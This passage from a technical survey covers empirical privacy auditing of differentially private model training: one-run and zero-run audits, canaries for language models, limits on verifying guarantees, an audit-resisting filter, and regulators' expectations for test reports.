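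Keinan and colleagues also worked out when a one-run audit can reach the true ε. The number of canaries that the output exposes at close to the worst-case level must grow without limit as the auditor adds more. Procedures that process every record separately meet this condition. DP-SGD adds the gradients together, so its canaries can interfere with one another. Giving each canary its own weight prevents this, but limits the auditor to as many canaries as the model has weights.

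Letting canaries interfere with one another somewhat can improve an audit. Keinan and colleagues audited 100 steps of DP-SGD on a model with 1,000 weights and a proven ε of 2, using only artificial gradients and making 100 guesses. The average lower limit on ε was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, because the auditor can be confident about more canaries in a larger pool. Beyond a certain number of canaries, the interference outweighed this gain.

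They also proposed an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the true result of each coin after guessing it. In the odd-or-even example, an auditor who knows all the earlier coins can get the last one right every time. They proved that the limit on ε still holds when the auditor has this extra information. On a single step of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse once there were more than five canaries per weight, while the adaptive one kept improving. Nobody has yet shown how well the adaptive audit works in a realistic training run.

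### Tighter limits from the shape of the noise

A single pair of ε and δ gives loose limits, so Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) test a whole trade-off function at once, such as the one for Gaussian DP with a particular μ. Their auditor can also group the canaries into sets, include one from each set in the training data, and guess which one it was. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) continues the communication approach and uses the ranking of the scores to choose the guesses most likely to be right.

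All of these methods reduce each canary's score to a guess of "member" or "non-member", which throws away how high the score was. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves. In a white-box audit of DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum over T steps, and each step contributes fresh noise plus, if the step's batch happened to include the canary, its clipped gradient. A sum of many such terms is close to a bell curve. With sampling probability q, clipping length C and noise of standard deviation σ at each step, the score divided by √T follows

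$$\text{non-member: } \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2) \qquad \text{member: } \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{T}\,qC,\ \ \sigma^2 + q(1-q)C^2\right)$$

In the paper's main example, T is 2,500, q is about 8.2%, C is 1 and σ is about 2.6. This centres the members' curve on 4.1 and the non-members' on 0, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve from the scores instead of using the developer's values, builds a 95% confidence region around the four estimates, and reports the smallest ε of any pair of curves in that region.

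Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and found lower limits on ε between 63% and 84% of the proven value. With 100 canaries, it gave higher limits than the two earlier methods did with nearly 2,500. They also planted three errors in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 8, which an audit can catch only if its lower limit is above 8.

| Training code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' method | Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Agrawal and colleagues' method |
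|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the proof assumes | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the assumed sampling probability | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The original one-run audit missed all three errors, even the one that nearly tripled ε, so a low result from it is weak evidence that the code is correct.

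The higher limits depend on the assumption that the scores follow bell curves, which requires that the real training images contribute nothing to the weights where the canaries are placed. Agrawal and colleagues compared their scores with 500 simulations that had no real images and found no difference beyond chance. The three planted errors only moved or widened the curves, which stayed bell-shaped. An error that changed the shape could make the reported ε too high or too low, whereas the guessing methods would remain valid. The 95% coverage of the confidence region that Agrawal and colleagues used is also approximate and requires a large number of canaries.

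### Language models

Auditors of language models often have to insert text because they cannot insert artificial gradients. The text must be unusual enough to leave a trace, but a model can fail to learn text that is too strange, especially in fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA). Panda and colleagues (2025) proposed canaries that repeat a pair of tokens that each appear once in the training data but never side by side.

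In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to write the canaries. They asked Gemma 3, an open Google model, for plausible internal emails from an American energy company around 2000, and raised the sampling temperature to make unlikely words more common. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and another 3,000 left out at random. They scored each canary by its log-probability after fine-tuning minus its log-probability before.

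High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect, ahead of real Enron emails, random tokens and Panda and colleagues' repeated pairs. Moderate temperatures worked best when the attacker had to complete the last ten tokens of a canary from the first 50. The most effective temperature also depended on how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. With a very small add-on, the model mostly memorised text to which it already assigned high probability.

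In these tests, the researchers estimate μ from the best threshold, chosen after seeing the scores, so the result is an estimate of leakage and not a valid lower limit like those of Steinke and colleagues. It is still useful for comparing canaries. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, using DP-SGD with so little noise that the proven μ was about 13,000, or about 572 on the more realistic assumption that each email took part in five steps. Neither value gives a meaningful guarantee. Only the high-temperature canaries gave an estimate above 1.35, the level at which an attack can catch 75% of members at an FPR of 25%. An auditor using any of the other canaries would have measured only a modest leak from this model.

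Some organisations release text generated by a model instead of the model itself, and the same canaries can be used to test whether that text leaks training data. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned 12-billion-weight model, fine-tuned a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the original canaries. Many were still detectable, and the second model could complete some of them. It leaked considerably less than the first model, so keeping the first model private helped, but the generated emails were still not safe to publish.

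### Auditing a model that is already trained

A regulator or journalist testing a released model cannot randomly choose which records to include in training, because the developer has already chosen the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the one-run audit to this case. The auditor tests the model on known members and known non-members. The two groups may differ in date or style, as in the language model benchmarks that blind attacks could beat, and an uncorrected audit would count that difference as leakage.

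Cebere and colleagues compare the one-run audit to a randomised medical trial and theirs to an observational study, where researchers have to correct for differences between the groups. They do this with a propensity score, π(x), the probability that record x is a member judging only by its content. The odds of membership then have two factors:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{member} \mid x, \text{model}]}{\Pr[\text{non-member} \mid x, \text{model}]} = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} \times (\text{a factor from the model, at most } e^{\varepsilon})$$

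The simplest correction subtracts the logarithm of the largest content factor of any record from the measured ε. If propensity scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, it subtracts 1.39, even if most scores are close to 0.5. A finer correction adjusts for each record separately by counting only some of the correct guesses. In the version for Gaussian DP, the auditor counts every correct guess about records with a propensity score of 0.5, one in four at a score of 0.8, and one in 99 at 0.99.

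In place of random inclusion, the zero-run method has to assume four things:

- The membership labels are correct.
- The records are independent draws, so that one record says nothing about another.
- The two groups overlap, so that content alone rarely settles whether a record is a member.
- The propensity scores are correct or err on the cautious side, by making the groups look more different than they are.

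In practice the auditor estimates the scores by training classifiers to separate the two groups. These classifiers must not use the audited model's outputs, or the correction would also remove real leakage. To allow for errors in the scores, Cebere and colleagues retrained the classifiers on 600 resampled datasets and reported a cautious value from the resulting range. The 95% confidence level of this method is only approximate.

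The first test was on a noisy sum with a true μ of 0.67. As the two groups became more different, the uncorrected audit's result rose above the true value, while the corrected limits stayed below it. The second test was on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned on WikiText-103, with text from another copy of GPT-2 as the non-members. The ranges cover six ways of estimating the propensity scores.

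| Passes through the training data | Lower limit on μ, corrected | Same audit, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.50–0.58 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67–0.76 | 1.86 |

The corrected limit after 150 passes corresponds to an ε of roughly 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This model was trained without differential privacy, so there is no proven ε to compare it with. On CIFAR-10, with generated images as non-members, the corrected limit on μ was about 0.6 for a classifier trained from scratch, and below 0.1 when only the last layer was trained on top of a fixed pretrained network.

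The correction cannot make up for poorly chosen non-members. Cebere and colleagues tried the Enron emails as members and a public spam collection as non-members, the same pair that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues had used as a control for extraction. Classifiers separated the two with an AUC of about 0.98 without querying any model, and the corrected limit fell to zero. Images generated with an earlier method failed as non-members in much the same way.

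Even an official test set can be an unreliable source of non-members. In a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could distinguish the training images from the supposedly matching test images with an AUC of up to 0.85. The collection also contains many consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame is a member and the next is a non-member, the model will behave almost identically on both, so the audit could report little leakage even if the model has memorised its training images.

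No test can prove that the propensity scores are right, but finding a classifier that separates the two groups better than the scores allow would prove them wrong. Cebere and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the scores, the records and the code so that others can look for such a classifier. If one exists, part of the reported leakage may come from how the records were chosen.

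## What an audit can and cannot establish

Audits are much better at disproving a privacy claim than at confirming one. A training procedure satisfies a claimed ε only if the DP inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack, so a single pair and attack that break the inequality refute the claim. Modi and colleagues write the true ε as the largest value that any combination of dataset, canary and attack can reach. An auditor tries only a few combinations, so the largest value found is at or below the true ε. If every attack fails, the true ε may be small, or the auditor may have missed a combination that would have revealed a leak.

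An audit refutes a privacy guarantee only if its confidence limit is valid and it measures the same thing as the guarantee. An auditor who inserts ten copies of a canary and finds an ε of 5 hasn't refuted a guarantee of 1 for single records, because that guarantee allows an ε of 10 for ten records. A refutation shows that the stated guarantee doesn't protect real people's records, but it doesn't show that those records leak, since the successful attack may have needed an artificial canary.

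### Why testing cannot verify a guarantee

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked whether enough testing could confirm a privacy guarantee. Their verifier receives a program that its owner claims is private. The verifier can run the program on any dataset, as often as necessary, but sees only the outputs. It must accept a true claim, and reject one that is false by more than a chosen margin, at least two thirds of the time in each case.

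Verifying a privacy guarantee is provably at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a verifier needs r outputs from each of two neighbouring datasets, and a program violates its claimed guarantee on the neighbouring datasets D and D′ by more than the verifier tolerates. An attacker has r outputs from one of the two and wants to know which. The attacker runs the program r times on D and gives both batches to the verifier, as if they came from two neighbouring datasets. If the unknown batch came from D, the batches have the same distribution, as they would under perfect privacy, and the verifier will probably accept. If it came from D′, the verifier will probably reject. The verifier's answer therefore lets the attacker infer which dataset the program used. A guarantee that a verifier can check with few runs must be weak, because a strong guarantee should make D and D′ hard to distinguish without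 a great many runs.

No finite number of runs is enough to verify a guarantee with δ = 0. The table illustrates Gilbert and McMillan's construction with example figures for two programs that almost always print the same word and very rarely print a second one.

| | Chance of the rare word on D | Chance of the rare word on D′ | True ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.76 in a billion | 2.06 in a billion | 1 |
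| Program B | 0.76 in a billion | 0.000000004 in a billion | 19 |

A verifier would have to run program A on D′ about 500 million times to expect to see the rare word once. Until the word appears, the two programs look identical. However many runs the verifier can do, an owner can defeat the test by making the word rarer.

A δ above zero lets the verifier ignore such rare events, so a finite test exists, but it is usually impractical. The number of runs it needs grows at least as fast as 1/α², where α is the error in δ that the verifier tolerates. Checking a δ of 10⁻⁵ to within an error of 10⁻⁵ would take on the order of 10 billion runs. The number of runs also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is extremely large for a trained model.

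These results assume that the verifier cannot see inside the program, that the owner may be dishonest, and that the outputs could follow any distribution over a finite set. The proofs rely on programs designed to hide their violations. Information from the owner helps, even if the verifier can't trust it. Given a full description of the claimed output distributions, the verifier can test a guarantee with δ above zero using a number of runs that grows only with the square root of the number of possible outputs. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee, which may fail for some datasets, or the owner must reveal more.

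Auditors of DP-SGD use this when they assume a Gaussian trade-off curve or inspect the code. Honest mistakes are also sometimes easier to find than deliberate concealment. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) tested its method on six programs known to violate differential privacy, one of which had required millions of outputs with earlier methods. Collecting that many is practical for a noisy sum that runs in a fraction of a second, but nobody can train a large model millions of times. Other work describes only what a tester can learn from limited data. For example, *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) constructs a confidence band for the trade-off function that is valid for a finite number of samples.

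### Explaining a gap between proven and audited ε

Suppose a developer has proved that ε is at most 8, and an audit shows only that ε is at least 1. The proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the auditor may have run too few trials or had less access than the proof allows an attacker. Several of these can be true at once.

The easiest explanation to check is that the audit used too few trials. The auditor can calculate the highest ε that a perfect attack could show with the same number of runs, and if that is below 8, the audit could not have reached the proven value. Small counts can also hide a real signal. If an attack flags 11 models trained with the canary and one trained without it, the ε estimated from the raw rates is 2.4, but the 95% lower confidence limit is zero, whether the auditor trained 1,000 models of each kind or 10,000. Modi and colleagues audited a classifier of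 handwritten digits with a proven ε of 10. The valid lower limit was 0.18 with 400 models, half of them used to choose the threshold, and 0.89 with 1,000 models. The training procedure was the same, so most of that difference was due to the size of the experiment.

An auditor can check whether an attack is too weak by running it on a model known to leak heavily, such as one trained without noise. The standard poisoning attack that Jagielski and colleagues tried in 2020 failed this check, because it detected almost no leakage even when DP-SGD added no noise. Poor reference data can also weaken an attack. Brännvall and colleagues cite a test in which an attack on a fine-tuned language model identified 18.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 4.9% when its reference model was trained on similar text from another source. An attack that passes the check on one model may still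 be weak on another.

If the same audit finds much more leakage when the auditor can see every training step or insert chosen gradients, restricted access probably explains the lower result without that access. The developer can then ask whether real attackers face the same restriction. Even if they do, the resulting protection may be impossible to prove in general. Brännvall and colleagues note that Annamalai (2024) constructed an artificial loss function for which the finished model leaks as much as all the training steps together, so no tighter limit on the finished model's leakage can hold for every way of training.

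Only a better proof can show that the old one was loose, as the 2016 analysis by Abadi and colleagues did. An audit result close to the proven value shows that the proof cannot be much improved for an attacker with that access. A low result can suggest where theorists should look, but it could mean either that the proof is loose or that nobody has yet invented a strong enough attack.

### The audited ε as a target

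Modi and colleagues propose that developers should try to lower the audited ε as well as the proven one, because training with a strong proven guarantee can reduce accuracy. Private training on CIFAR-10 reached only about 60% accuracy with a proven ε of 1, and passed 80% only at an ε of about 8, which guarantees little privacy. Between two procedures with the same proven ε and accuracy, Modi and colleagues would prefer the one that better resists known audits.

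Their filter for DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Whenever a record appears in a batch, the filter gives it a score. In most of the experiments, this is the largest entry in the record's gradient.
2. After each pass through the data, the filter drops the five highest-scoring records of each class from the rest of the training.
3. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of the MNIST training images and 10% of those in CIFAR-10.

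The proof still holds because a score depends only on the record and on the model so far, which DP-SGD has already made private. Suppose one dataset has records with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and its neighbour has the same records plus one that scores 8. Dropping the top two from each leaves 4 and 2 in the first, and 7, 4 and 2 in the second. The datasets still differ by one record, but it is now the one that scores 7. This holds however many times the filter runs, provided the training method doesn't depend on the order of the records.

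The table shows audits of small networks with a proven ε of 10. Each audit used 400 models. The researchers made the altered image by changing an image in small steps until a model gave it a wrong label they had chosen.

| Canary | Data | Audited ε, no filter | Audited ε, with filter | Test accuracy, no filter | Test accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
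| Altered image | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| ClipBKD | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| ClipBKD | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

These figures are not valid lower limits, because Modi and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the scores and assumed a Gaussian trade-off curve. They accepted these shortcuts, which earlier audits had also used, because both tend to raise the audited ε and so make the filter look worse. They also published results without the shortcuts for 25 combinations of dataset, network and proven ε, using half of the models only to choose the threshold and making no assumption about the curve. The lower limit for unfiltered DP-SGD was then zero in 21 of the 25, so most of these audits were too small to detect leakage that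 the filter could remove.

A defence designed to defeat known audits may fail against a new one, as Aerni and colleagues found with five earlier defences. Modi and colleagues looked for such failures themselves. They optimised a canary to stay below the filter's cut-off, but the filter still caught it about a sixth of the way through training on average. Inserting gradients directly worked much better. They inserted 500 canary gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, which cancelled out without the filter. The filter removed the 500 but left the 600 to push the model in one direction, which raised the audited ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not contradict the proven ε of 10, which is for one record. They could not reproduce the effect with real inputs because they couldn't control the size of the gradients.

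Modi and colleagues reply that the audited ε was never a guarantee and can change as new attacks appear. They recommend adding those attacks to the tests and then improving the defences. Unlike most earlier defences, theirs also has a proven ε, so no new attack can cause more leakage than the proof allows. This is an advantage, but a proven ε of 10 still allows serious leakage.

The filter may also hide the errors that audits are best at finding. Modi and colleagues ran it without noise, so the training had no privacy guarantee. The attack that had identified 28.5% of canaries under the HAMP defence identified only 0.95% at an FPR of 0.1%, which on its own would suggest an ε of about 2.3. An auditor who relied on these canaries could approve code that left out the noise. Auditing the training code with the filter off, before measuring the filtered model, would reduce this risk.

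Filtering also affects some people more than others. Modi and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 0.5% of each class had the less common colour. The filter removed all the minority images and only about 1% of the others. When the minority made up a quarter of each class, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the minority images. A hospital using such a filter might protect patients with rare conditions mainly by removing their records from the training data, so the model would learn little about them.

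### What regulators ask of a test

European data protection authorities rely on tests to judge whether a model is anonymous, in which case data protection law does not apply to it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) tells them to review the developer's documentation and gives a non-exhaustive list of methods that could support a claim of anonymity, including resistance to attacks. A presentation by the EDPB (2025) secretariat lists attacks to test, including membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction. However, in a passage of the opinion that Brännvall and colleagues quote, the EDPB notes that success against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

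The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on 30 October 2026. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the draft requires the likelihood of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual in the data, and an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. That is a demanding standard for a test whose statistical power comes from averaging over many people. The draft also asks developers to document their tests, but it does not explain how to design one or how much weight to give a result.

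As Brännvall and colleagues describe it, NIST's guidance on evaluating differential privacy, SP 800-226, likewise treats audits as useful for finding errors but unable to prove that a guarantee holds. It also offers loose starting points for ε: about 0.1 is generally strong, values below 1 are reasonable, and values near 20 may give no meaningful protection. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε.

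Authorities often decide with little or no test evidence. Findata, the Finnish authority for secondary use of health data, asks anyone who wants to export a trained model to answer 28 questions, only one of which is about attack testing. In a 2022 pilot, the Swedish data protection authority considered two healthcare providers that wanted to train a model together without exchanging patient records. It concluded that it could not rule out each provider gaining access to the other's personal data, because it was possible for either to attempt a membership or model inversion attack on the shared model.

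### Tests as measuring instruments

Brännvall and colleagues argue that privacy tests should meet the same standards as laboratory measurements. Before anyone uses a test as evidence, its designers should establish its detection limit (the smallest leakage it reliably finds), its bias (the systematic difference between its result and what the same attack would achieve on the released model) and its uncertainty.

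If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand and the model leaks nothing, running the test on 1,000 members will flag one of them on average. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9%. At the usual 5% level, the tester therefore needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

If the model exposes exactly four people and the attack catches all of them, the test always reaches four flags. The main calculation by Brännvall and colleagues instead gives every member the same chance of being exposed, so the number of exposed people varies randomly. The test then reaches four flags 95% of the time only if that chance is at least 0.67%, which means about seven exposed people on average. The required average rises to about 14 if the attack catches half of the exposed people, and to 68 if it catches a tenth. The next table uses the same calculation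 for an attack that catches every exposed person.

| Members tested | FPR | Flags needed | Average number of exposed people the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 118 | 36 |

A larger test can detect leaks that affect a smaller share of the members, but the number of people who can be affected without the test detecting it increases. These limits also assume that the tester knows the FPR exactly. If the tester estimates it from 1,000 non-members and the attack flags one of them, the attack must flag seven members instead of four for a positive result.

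Suppose a hospital runs the test on 1,000 patients and gets one flag, the number expected by chance. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of flags is 4.7, so after subtracting the one expected by chance, three or four patients could still be exposed. The hospital can correctly report that it detected no leakage, but the result doesn't show that the model meets a standard that covers every individual.

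The detection limit depends on the share of exposed records that the attack catches, which the tester can learn only from cases with known leakage. The designers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data, copied a known fraction of training records into a dataset and checked whether the reported risk rose with that fraction. For one of their three attacks, it did not rise on two of the datasets. The tester's resources also affect the share caught. In an image test by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack found 12.9% of members at an FPR of 1% with 64 shadow models. With eight, it found 9.2% when it used one variance for all records and 2.7% when it estimated a separate variance for each.

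EU rules on drug residues in food-producing animals allow a laboratory to use a screening method only if it wrongly passes at most 5% of the samples that should fail. A similar rule for models could compare the upper confidence limit on leakage, rather than the estimate, with a threshold chosen in advance. This would stop a developer from passing simply because the test was small.

Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with a laboratory. A chemist can get a sample whose contents are known independently of the method, and the next sample will behave much like it. A model's leakage depends on its data and training, so a test that works on one model may not work on another. Placing canaries in the released model's training data avoids part of this problem, because the tester learns how well the attack works on that model. The tester still has to assume that the most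 exposed real people resemble the canaries. Their paper is a position paper that doesn't evaluate any test methods, and they don't know of any shared collection of reference cases for testers.

### What a test report should contain

Opinion 28/2024 expects developers to report how they tested a model, who did it, when, to what extent and with what results. Brännvall and colleagues suggest a fuller list, which would let someone judge the result without repeating the test:

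- The form of the release (weights or a query service), and what the test assumes about the attacker's knowledge and access.
- Who ran the test, and whether they were independent of the people deciding on the release.
- The attacks, measures and pass criteria that the tester fixed beforehand, and where the non-members came from.
- The detection limit, the lowest FPR that the records could support, and how the designers validated the method.
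- The results with their uncertainty, including those of comparison attacks and those for the most exposed records.
- Any differential privacy guarantee, with its parameters, its unit of privacy and the variant of differential privacy.
- The chance that a flagged person really was a member, for several base rates.
- The results of earlier rounds, and the events that would require a new test, such as the publication of a stronger attack.

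The items about earlier rounds and fixed criteria matter because a developer who retrains and retests until a model passes may have been lucky. The developer also has to run the test before deleting the training data. If the data is gone and the report gives only an average, nobody can tell a patient who withdraws consent after the release whether the model reveals anything about them.

### Released weights and later attacks

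An audit result can become outdated when someone invents a better attack. The provider of a query service can respond by limiting its answers, retraining the model or shutting the service down, although users keep the answers they already have. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run any later attack on them.

Weights also reveal more than a membership test measures. The best-established membership attacks use only a model's outputs, so testers often run the same tests on released weights as on a query service. But Brännvall and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights. Query limits aren't fully reliable either. The same paper describes one provider's report of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges to train imitations of its model. A test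 that allows the attacker only one account's queries would underestimate what the people behind such a campaign could learn.

As a precaution, an auditor can test against an attacker who knows more than anyone is likely to know, such as every training record except one. This leaves a margin for attackers with more data or computing power, but not for better attack methods. Under the draft guidelines, developers should consider reasonably foreseeable technical developments, but Brännvall and colleagues find it unclear whether these include attacks that nobody has yet invented. If re-identification later becomes likely, the data would legally count as personal again, but that would not retrieve copies already distributed.

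Unlearning, which removes one person's influence from a trained model, wouldn't change the copies already released either. Even if the developer still controls the model, approximate unlearning needs its own test. In one study that Brännvall and colleagues cite, two recent unlearning methods increased leakage from more than half of the remaining records.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend audits in addition to a differential privacy guarantee, because audits give a clearer view of practical risk. But only the guarantee, if the proof and code are correct, sets a limit that a new attack cannot overturn. The proven ε therefore matters more for released weights, which cannot be recalled, than for a query service, which can be withdrawn. Large models often need a loose guarantee to remain accurate, and then both the proof and a clean audit give little information about what an attacker could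 do in ten years. A hospital whose model has only a loose guarantee can keep the weights private and offer a query service instead.
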